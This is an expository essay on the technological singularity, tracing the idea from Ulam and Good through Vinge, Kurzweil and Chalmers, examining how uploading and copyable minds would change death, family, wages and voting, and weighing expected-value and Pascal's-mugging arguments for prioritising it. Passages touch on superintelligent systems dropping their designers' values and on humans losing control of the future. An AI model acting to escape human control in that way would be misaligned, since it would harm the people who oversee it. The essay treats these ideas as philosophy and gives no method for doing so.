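# Why a technological singularity would matter for long-term priorities

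## What the singularity thesis says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines that can design better machines cause change so fast and so deep that human affairs could not go on as before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the approaching event is transforming every institution and aspect of human life, "from sexuality to spirituality", and that it will change the concepts people use to make sense of their lives, from business models to the human life cycle, "including death itself".

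Kurzweil places the singularity in the future but says it is already changing institutions. He compares it to a black hole, which disturbs matter and energy well before they reach its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. He is making two claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The first, which few people would dispute, is that technology already changes institutions at a growing rate. The second, which is the singularity thesis itself, is that this growth leads to a period in which change transforms human life irreversibly. The case for the thesis took shape over about fifty years.

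### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which life could not continue in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x is undefined at x = 0 and grows without limit as x gets closer to 0. Ulam gave no date for the singularity, did not mention thinking machines, and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word.

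The mechanism came from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that human survival depends on building one early. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil and several others quote this passage without the proviso.

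The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's mechanism. The earliest passage in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry comes from *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As evidence, he observed that writers who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow things down. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: people might build AI, computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.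 Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part, whereas he read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would by itself bring only a glut of riches.

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new hardware would then perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second, matching all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's hardware would exceed all human brains a billionfold. Kurzweil chose this later date because he judged that only then would the expansion of intelligence be profound enough, so the date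 depends on what he counts as profound as well as on the arithmetic. AI Impacts found it unclear why the events of the 2030s would not already be disruptive.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated his date of 2045 and defined the singularity as people merging with AI and multiplying their own computing power millions of times. The famous dates therefore refer to different events. Good predicted when an ultraintelligent machine would be built, and Vinge when the first superhuman intelligence of any kind would appear. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, sixteen years before his singularity.

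### Senses of the word and reasons for concern

*The Singularity* (2010), by David Chalmers, was the first detailed philosophical treatment of the subject, and it distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers took to be the core one, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Hardly anybody forecasts a singularity in the strict sense. Kurzweil says that he uses the word as a metaphor and that exponential growth never reaches infinity.

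In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted arguments about the singularity into three schools. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim, and the three give quite different reasons to worry.

The accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, observes that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict when a given technology will arrive. People plan laws, careers and pensions around a guess about how much the world will change in a working lifetime. Faster change could make that guess badly wrong, even if no machine ever surpasses a human being.

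Vinge's event horizon school holds that the singularity would make the future unpredictable. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and a future produced by better minds would differ in kind. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. This claim is an awkward reason to prioritize the singularity, because if nobody can foresee anything beyond it, nobody can tell which present actions would improve the outcome. Vinge did not hold the strong claim consistently. He compared the onset to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought that people were free to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

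The intelligence explosion school follows Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process continues at electronic speed until it reaches physical limits. People would then lose their place as the most capable designers on the planet, and with it much of their influence over the future. Chalmers noted that what happens in a world with superintelligence may depend largely on what the superintelligent systems value.

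Yudkowsky complained that writers mix these three ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict, so nobody can consistently accept Kurzweil's dated forecasts, Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable, and Good's intelligence explosion all at once. Someone who makes forecasts for 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is denying both that the period is unpredictable and that progress speeds up once machines take over the work.

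### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers put the case for an intelligence explosion into a form in which an opponent has to say which step fails:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI beyond any human will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI beyond any human exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

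"Human-level" means at least as intelligent as an average person. In his version, superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought years was a reasonable guess for the later steps.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which keeps machine consciousness out of the argument, because a system that behaves superintelligently will transform the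 world whether or not it feels anything.

The second premise holds if people build the first human-level AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since people don't get more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original either. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, and Chalmers expected that even a copied brain would help researchers find an extendible method.

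For the third premise, Chalmers relied on Good's loop and on his own "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The premise depends on this thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve with each generation, the total gain never gets much past 21 per cent. Critics have challenged each step of the argument. In *Introduction* (2012), written for a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, Awret recounts that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is computational, Drew McDermott doubted that the methods extend, and Igor Aleksander expected diminishing returns in design.

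Chalmers held that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single measurable quantity. It requires some self-amplifying capacity, perhaps programming skill, whose growth also increases other capacities that people care about. An explosion in programming skill would matter enormously if skill in science or in making weapons rose with it, and rather less if programming skill rose alone. Chalmers thought this link was more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

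A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because counting everything that could prevent a singularity would have made his conclusion almost trivial. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives. People may not want to build such machines, or may forbid it, and the machines may decline to build their own successors. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. Vinge had thought they could not prevent a singularity, because every advance brings such a large military and commercial advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they mostly agreed with Vinge. This disagreement matters more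 than most for setting priorities because people can try to change motives, whereas they can't change laws of physics.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers traces a separate argument, that machines would get faster as well as cleverer through Good's loop, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. These intervals (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, within which speed would double an unlimited number of times. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but ten doublings would already make the machines 1,024 times as fast, a day or two before the four years were up.

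Either explosion could happen without the other. Each generation of machines might be cleverer than the last but take just as long to design. Or the machines might get faster but no cleverer, which might achieve little. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which would live through a thousand years of dog life, perhaps without arriving at one human insight. If both explosions happen together, speed can easily grow much more than intelligence. Chalmers supposes that every round doubles speed and increases intelligence by 10 per cent. After ten rounds, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

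### What later writers call it

Much of the later literature avoids the word "singularity". Where Vinge or Kurzweil would have used it, recent authors tend to write "superintelligence" or "transformative AI", which usually means AI whose effects on society rival those of the industrial revolution. These terms are easier to argue about, but they cover less. "Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability, not how or how quickly a system reached it. "Transformative AI" refers to the size of an effect, which a system could have without outdoing the best human designers. Neither term implies Good's loop, Vinge's horizon, or the merging of people with machines that Kurzweil looks forward to. An argument for urgency that relies on sudden change therefore has to show separately that the change would be sudden. Some writers do so using Good's term, "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three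 types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between an explosion that better software alone could drive, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs better chip production as well.

In 2026 the word "singularity" came back into use, mostly in the loose sense. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that the world was now in the singularity, and Elon Musk agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had put humanity only in its "foothills". *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) notes that they were using one word for different positions. Jack Clark of Anthropic lectured on the same theme at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October. In *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark (2026) thought it evident that the early stages had arrived, since AI was starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. *Welcome to the singularity*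 (Kahn, 2026) defines the term as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, which is the concern of the accelerating change school. Good's sense instead requires machines to improve their successors without people directing the work. In 2025 Altman described a "larval" version of this, which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code with full autonomy.

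### Expected value and longtermism

Chalmers thought that even a small chance of a singularity gives people reason to consider how they might steer it. This kind of reasoning uses expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic that is certain to save 10 lives or a flood wall that will save 3,000 lives if a great flood comes and none if it does not. If the chance of the flood is 1 in 100, the expected value of the wall is 0.01 × 3,000, or 30 lives, and the wall is the better choice by this measure, although it will probably save no one. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected value falls to 3 lives and the clinic is the better choice, so the decision can depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows very well.

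Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what people do now can affect how their lives go. The singularity thesis is older than this view and does not depend on it. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote largely about events they expected within a few decades, so someone who cared only about people alive at the time could have been as alarmed or as hopeful about those events as any longtermist.

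## What would change in human life, from sexuality to death

Kurzweil's claim that the singularity would change every institution is easier to test if we ask which facts about human beings each institution depends on. Marriage, inheritance, wages, voting and punishment are sets of rules, and the people who made them took certain facts for granted. People age and die. A child has two biological parents and takes nearly twenty years to raise. Skilled workers are scarce because each needs years of training. Each person has one mind in one body. Lawmakers rarely write these facts down because they have had no reason to imagine them ceasing to be true.

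An institution changes fundamentally when a fact it depends on stops being true. The contraceptive pill caused a small change of this kind. Once sex no longer carried a high risk of pregnancy, many courtship rules that had made sense as protection against unplanned children lost their purpose. Writers on the singularity expect larger changes of the same kind in death, family, work and politics.

### Death

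Medicine might end ageing without thinking machines. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil expected biotechnology to slow ageing first. Nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, would then stop it by destroying germs, correcting errors in DNA and removing toxins. He cited an estimate by Robert Freitas, who studies medical nanotechnology, that people would live more than 1,000 years if doctors could prevent 90 per cent of naturally occurring medical problems. They would still die eventually. If nobody aged and everyone had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, people would live about 1,000 years on average, but half would die within 700.

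An end to aging would by itself upset many social arrangements. Pension funds assume that retired people die after a decade or two. Young people inherit houses and move into senior jobs because older people die or retire. A ruler who never aged might stay in power indefinitely.

To guard against the remaining accidents, Kurzweil proposes that people store the patterns that underlie their knowledge, skills and personality, and restart from the copy if the body fails. Whether anybody would survive in this way is a question about personal identity. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) examines it for several kinds of uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model that simulates how the neurons behave. In gradual uploading,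 a tiny device would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, and this would repeat until no original neurons were left. Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain and leave it working, though Chalmers saw no suitable technology coming soon.

Chalmers argues that a person could stay conscious while her neurons are replaced one by one with artificial parts, although some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Suppose that each new part does exactly what the old neuron did. The patient then behaves as before and keeps saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and none. If it fades, then at some point she might see in black and white while sincerely describing colours, and so be badly wrong about her own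 experience. Chalmers finds both so implausible that he concludes her consciousness stays. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

Even if an upload of you were conscious, it might not be you. A perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as you, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead. Chalmers gives an argument on each side of whether a person would survive uploading. In the argument against survival, a nondestructive scan of a man called Dave leaves two people, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. We would naturally say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Destructive uploading would then seem to kill the original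 person and leave a copy.

Now suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. Nobody could name the month in which Dave died, so he seems to survive. If he can survive a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he could not survive one that takes a day, takes a minute or happens all at once. But replacing the whole brain at once is destructive uploading, which is death according to the earlier argument.

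The two arguments cannot both be sound. Someone who thinks that Dave survives can reply that the nondestructive scan splits him and that he lives on in both branches, which leaves two people with a claim to the same house. Someone who thinks that he dies can reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced over many years, but a replica built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people survive a gradual one. He cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked whether a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter. Of these, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death.

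Trying uploading would not show whether people survive it. An upload would remember being the original person and report that the operation had worked, whether or not that person had died. Chalmers expects most people to accept gradual uploading once their friends have gone through it. If they then accepted destructive uploading on the same evidence, and pessimists were right that it kills the original person, a whole population could die without anyone noticing.

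Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects people to value life less once it is easy to copy, since they value it partly because replacing it takes so much work. He asks why anyone would turn down a dangerous but enjoyable activity if the worst outcome was a restart from yesterday's backup. This fits his view that a copy preserves identity. On the pessimistic view that it does not, the daredevil dies and someone else wakes up with his memories. Being easy to replace also doesn't make a life worth less to the person living it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that copying could cause far more death than there is now. Hardware owners would have a reason to delete a digital mind, which runs on a computer, as soon as a more productive version came out, so minds able to live for ages might last only a short time.

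### Sexuality and family

Kurzweil's claims about sex are mostly about bodies. He says that in a virtual reality that supplied all the senses from within the nervous system, you could take any body you liked, and your romantic partner could pick a different one for you. A couple could choose their sex, age and looks for an evening, though much law and custom treats these as fixed.

Reproduction would change more, but only for minds that run on computers. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of "ems", or brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that keep those people's habits and styles of thought. An em reproduces by copying itself. The copy is an adult with all of the original's memories up to that moment, so a new worker requires no mate, pregnancy or schooling. Hanson expects children to be rare. He thinks much of the family's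 role would pass to the clan, which consists of all the copies of one original person, and that its members would trust one another more than identical twins do now. Since ems would not need sex to reproduce, some might suppress it, but he expects the desire for sex and for lasting couples to persist.

Most governments have never had to limit how many children people have, because biology already does. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. The welfare system would then soon go bankrupt unless the state restricted births, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. People who regard the freedom to have children as a basic right formed that view in a world where biology kept the number low.

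People already have artificial partners, which require neither ems nor virtual bodies. In 1999 Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 people would be starting relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers, which was a few years too early. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. In the same year, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

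Hanson expects ems to have "open-source" lovers, available to anyone, who would set a minimum standard that other partners would have to beat. If such companions were conscious, it would matter whether they had agreed to the role. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent would reliably protect them, because a developer could engineer a mind to consent, or one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass to meet demand.

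### Work and income

A hospital pays a surgeon well because few people can do the job and training another takes many years. An employer who had one trained em surgeon could make as many copies as there was hardware to run. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each kind of job would then fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

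Suppose the hardware for one em costs $3,000 a year, training a lawyer costs $300,000, and a career lasts ten years. A single em lawyer has to earn $33,000 a year to cover both costs. If 10,000 copies split the training cost, each pays $30, or $3 a year, and the wage can fall to $3,003 a year, which few human lawyers could live on.

Hanson thinks that once about 1,000 scanned people, or "ems", were competing for jobs, almost all wages would fall to within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware. Ems would do most work by making copies of themselves at the start of a working day, which would end or retire when it was over. They would see this less as death than as choosing not to remember a part of themselves. The economy might double every few weeks. Humans could not earn wages, but their total wealth would rise fast because their assets would grow with the economy, even as their share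 of all wealth shrank. People who own stocks or land would do well, while those who had only their ability to work would need help from relatives, charity or the state.

A critic at Econlib (2016) objected that Hanson infers what ems will do from what people typically do, even though he says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Employers would presumably pick humble workaholics with little private life, and if so, most details of em life would be roughly the opposite of what he describes. The objection weakens Hanson's predictions about love, ritual and status more than those about wages, since workers who asked for nothing would push wages down further.

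He also assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived, which now looks less likely. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems trained on text and code already do a good deal of skilled work. But the argument about wages depends only on employers being able to copy labour cheaply, whether or not that labour comes from ems. The research group Epoch AI has made a version of the argument for AI in general. If AI workers multiply much faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, each extra worker has less to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall.

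A simple textbook model gives a rough estimate of the effect on wages. Suppose that owners of capital receive a third of all income and that human and AI workers are interchangeable. If the number of workers then rises a thousandfold and the amount of capital stays the same, output rises a hundredfold and the wage falls by 90 per cent. Wages would fall less if capital grew too, and people might keep jobs in which customers insist on a human being.

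### Law and politics

Elections give each adult one vote, which works partly because nobody can produce more adults quickly. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change this rule or regulate the production of minds.

Suppose Anna is a digital mind who can vote for mayor in a town with 100,000 voters. Her candidate is set to lose by 49,700 votes to 50,300. The day before the election, Anna makes a thousand copies of herself. Each copy remembers Anna's life, shares her opinions and has as good a reason as the original to think that she is Anna. If they all vote, her candidate wins by 50,700 to 50,300. If running a copy for a day costs $10, Anna has bought the result for $10,000, and the other side could do the same at the next election.

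The town could deny the copies a vote. This would protect the result but leave a thousand adults, whose minds are just like a citizen's, with no say in the laws they live under. Officials would also have to decide which of the 1,001 was the real voter, and a digital mind may have no body to identify it. The town could make the copies wait eighteen years, as children do, but a patient faction would start copying earlier.

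Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If Anna made 1,000 copies of herself, each Anna would have 1/1,001 of a vote, so she would gain no voting power by copying. This is fair enough at first, since the copies have the same opinions she does. It becomes less fair over time, because thirty years later the Annas may have different jobs, friends and politics but will still be sharing one vote.

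Hanson agrees that one vote per em would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by an em's speed would be feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Since a faster em costs proportionately more to run, this comes close to weighting votes by money. Limits on copying would need monitoring too. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to be able to govern what happens on any computer that can house a mind, including privately owned ones. To protect privacy, they imagine a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and discards its memory of everything else.

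Anna also owns a house. If each copy had a full claim to it, the claims would be worthless. If Anna and her 1,000 copies divided it, they would all be poor, although she had been comfortable before. Public benefits are harder to divide. Suppose a state pays each of a million citizens $1,000 a month, and 99 million digital minds then qualify as well. The same budget now pays everyone $10. A digital mind might manage on that, but a human being would starve. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary principles of equal treatment can lead to this outcome without any ill will towards human beings.

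Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that would give 99.99 per cent of all resources to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They expect the economy to be so much larger by then that the small share might give people at least 90 per cent of what they would want from having everything. Such a bargain would be hard to keep when one side vastly outnumbers the other. One option is to create digital minds that want to uphold it, though Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to engineer somebody's consent in advance.

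Copying minds would also complicate criminal law. If one copy of Anna robs a bank and then deletes herself, only the other copies are left to punish. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility, just as courts hold a woman of fifty answerable for what she did at thirty. A copy who split off after Anna planned the robbery may resemble the robber more closely than the woman of fifty resembles her younger self. A copy who split off before Anna thought of the robbery would have a much better defence.

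### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil attached dates to many of these changes. In The Futurist in 2006, he wrote that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. He expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, human-level AI around 2029, and virtual reality for all the senses during the 2020s. Genetic research has since led to messenger-RNA vaccines and treatments for some inherited diseases, but people still age much as they did in 2006. Nobody has built the nanotechnology he had in mind, which would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Virtual reality still requires headsets and mainly involves sight and hearing.

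AI has kept much closer to Kurzweil's schedule. More than two years before 2029, Clark noted that it was already doing some work at the frontier of science. Kurzweil had expected nanotechnology to come first, partly because microscopic robots would scan brains and show engineers how they work, but AI companies did not need them. As a result, software alone has begun to change work and companionship, but the changes that require new machinery inside the body have not started.

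Kurzweil allowed for the reverse order, in which powerful AI solves the remaining design problems in nanotechnology. The nearest thing to evidence for this comes from research on ageing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that works on extending healthy life, reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In cells in a dish, the new versions raised the markers of this change more than fiftyfold and improved the repair of DNA damage. It would take years of trials to show that any treatment slows ageing in people.

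People disagree about how to score forecasts like these. Kurzweil recalls a conference in 2003 at which James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years. The first highly effective weight-loss drugs reached the market in 2021, closer to Kurzweil's date than to Watson's. But they work largely by making people want to eat less, which neither man predicted.

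Kurzweil has graded his own forecasts generously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he reviewed 108 of the predictions in his 1999 book and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct by the end of 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* put his accuracy at no more than 50 per cent, but still rated him an acceptable forecaster because predictions this specific would seldom come true by chance. His forecasts for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements from the same book and rated more than half of them false and about 12 per cent true. The statements on virtual reality did especially badly.

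Some of the failed predictions may only be late. Two of the predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true in 2020, when a pandemic kept people at home. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. Trends in computing can help us estimate when an institution could change, but they are a poor guide to when people will want to change it.

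### Size, value and reversibility

Kurzweil writes that the singularity will transform human life irreversibly and that it will be "neither utopian nor dystopian". He expects the change to be large and permanent but leaves open whether it will be good. People who call a technology "transformative" often conflate size, permanence and benefit, although a change can have any one of them without the others.

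Artificial partners could alter family life for billions of people, but a society that came to regret them could probably return to its old habits within a generation or two. A drug that stopped ageing would be a bigger change, and most people now alive would welcome it, but anybody could stop taking it. Destructive uploading cannot be undone, because nobody can restore the original brain, and whether the person survives depends on an unsolved problem about identity. A collapse in wages looks reversible as long as voters can tax what machines produce and share it out, but much less so if humans have also lost control of the vote.

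How much priority a change deserves depends on its size, but also on how much better one outcome would be than another and whether people can still influence which one happens. If a huge change would go well without any help, or badly whatever anyone did, money spent on it would do more good elsewhere. The difference between outcomes can be far greater when they are permanent. Suppose Anna's town lets every copy vote and is badly governed as a result. If it repeals the rule after twenty years, it has suffered twenty years of bad government. If the copies become numerous enough to block repeal for 10,000 years, the same initial change does 500 times as much harm.

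## The argument from large stakes and a small chance

People who doubt that a singularity will happen can still ask whether it is likely enough to prepare for. Chalmers based his practical case on this weaker question. An intelligence explosion, he wrote, could cure all known diseases and end poverty, or it could start an arms race between machines and wipe out the human race. So if there is "even a small chance" of one, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they can improve the outcome.

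In 2010 Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half, but arguing from a small chance lets him address sceptics who would put it far lower. Among the philosophers and scientists who replied to his paper, McDermott thought people should talk about environmental catastrophe and nuclear war instead, and Daniel Dennett preferred our dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can matter less than another and still deserve attention. If the chance of a singularity in the next century is even 1 per cent, he thought, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

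### What the argument assumes

Since even a huge change is worth working on only if people can affect how it goes, Chalmers's argument needs more premises than the two he emphasised:

1. The chance of a singularity is not negligible.
2. The difference between a good outcome and a bad one is very large.
3. What people do now can affect which outcome occurs.
4. People can tell which changes would be improvements.
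5. Effort spent on the singularity does more good than the same effort spent elsewhere.

Chalmers was much more tentative about what people can change and whether they would recognise an improvement. He wrote that nobody knows what the world would be like after a singularity, and that even someone who knew might struggle to say how good it was. He distinguished how good an outcome is for a particular person and those they care about from how good it is from a neutral standpoint. Machines replacing humanity would be bad for us, but someone who thinks lives are worth more when they are more intelligent and complex could count it as an improvement. Two people who disagreed about this could agree on every forecast and still work against each other.

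How much people can influence the outcome depends partly on an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that a being could be perfectly rational and have any values. If he was right, the values that designers give the first advanced systems may shape everything that follows. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence brings rationality with it, a superintelligent system might discard the values its designers gave it and adopt better ones. The designers would then have less influence over the outcome, but they would also need less. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain.

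### Chance, stakes and share

A simple formula gives the expected value of early work:

value = chance × stakes × share

The chance is the probability of a singularity. The stakes are the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one. The share is the fraction of that difference the work can be expected to secure, for example by making the bad outcome less likely.

Suppose the chance of a singularity is 0.1 and the stakes are 8 billion lives, roughly everyone now alive. Suppose also that a $1 million research programme would reduce the probability of losing those lives, if a singularity happens, by 1 in 100,000. The programme's expected value is 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.00001, or 8,000 lives. If it reduces the probability by only 1 in a billion, its expected value is 0.8 lives.

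The same $1 million would save about 333 lives if it were spent on vitamin A supplements. This assumes that the supplements save a life for about $3,000, a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that Tarsney uses in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The research programme does 24 times as much good as the supplements if its share is 1 in 100,000, but about 1/400 as much if its share is 1 in a billion. The two do equal good at a share of about 1 in 2.4 million.

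Nobody has measured the share. Estimates of 1 per cent and 90 per cent for the chance of a singularity differ by a factor of 90, whereas the two shares in the example differ by a factor of 10,000. The result therefore depends mostly on the share, which is the least known factor, but most public argument about the singularity is about the chance that it will happen.

Averaging over the possible shares does not solve the problem. If you think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the share is the larger of the two, the expected value of the research is about 81 lives, and buying the supplements is the better choice. If you raise the 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the expected value is about 400 lives, and funding the research is better. Few people could say which of these two probabilities the evidence supports.

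### Pascal's mugging

The probability that the programme prevents a disaster is 1 in a million with the larger share and 1 in 10 billion with the smaller. Many philosophers doubt that expected value is a good guide to bets with such small chances of success.

Yudkowsky named the best-known example "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) wrote it as a dialogue of the same name. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic powers to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one day his wallet is worth, and he hands it over.

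Yudkowsky's original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, explains why believing larger promises less may not be enough of a defence. One common way of assigning probabilities gives higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and a very short description can specify an enormous number. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. With one more arrow, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The mugger can therefore increase his promise far faster than its probability falls.

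One difference between work on the singularity and Pascal's mugging is that the mugger can always raise his offer, while the number of people now alive is fixed. If only they count, a chance of less than 1 in 8 billion of saving them all is worth less than saving one life for certain, so the stakes can't make up for an extremely small probability. They can if future people also count, because there might be so many of them.

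The other is that small contributions to safety can add up. If a thousand programmes each reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would reduce it by about 1 per cent. Each funder is like a voter who is very unlikely to decide the election but belongs to a group that will. Muggings do not add up in this way. If all 8 billion people on Earth each met a different mugger and had an independent 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being paid, the probability that anyone would be paid would be less than 1 in a million.

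### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Critics call it fanatical to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest good, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

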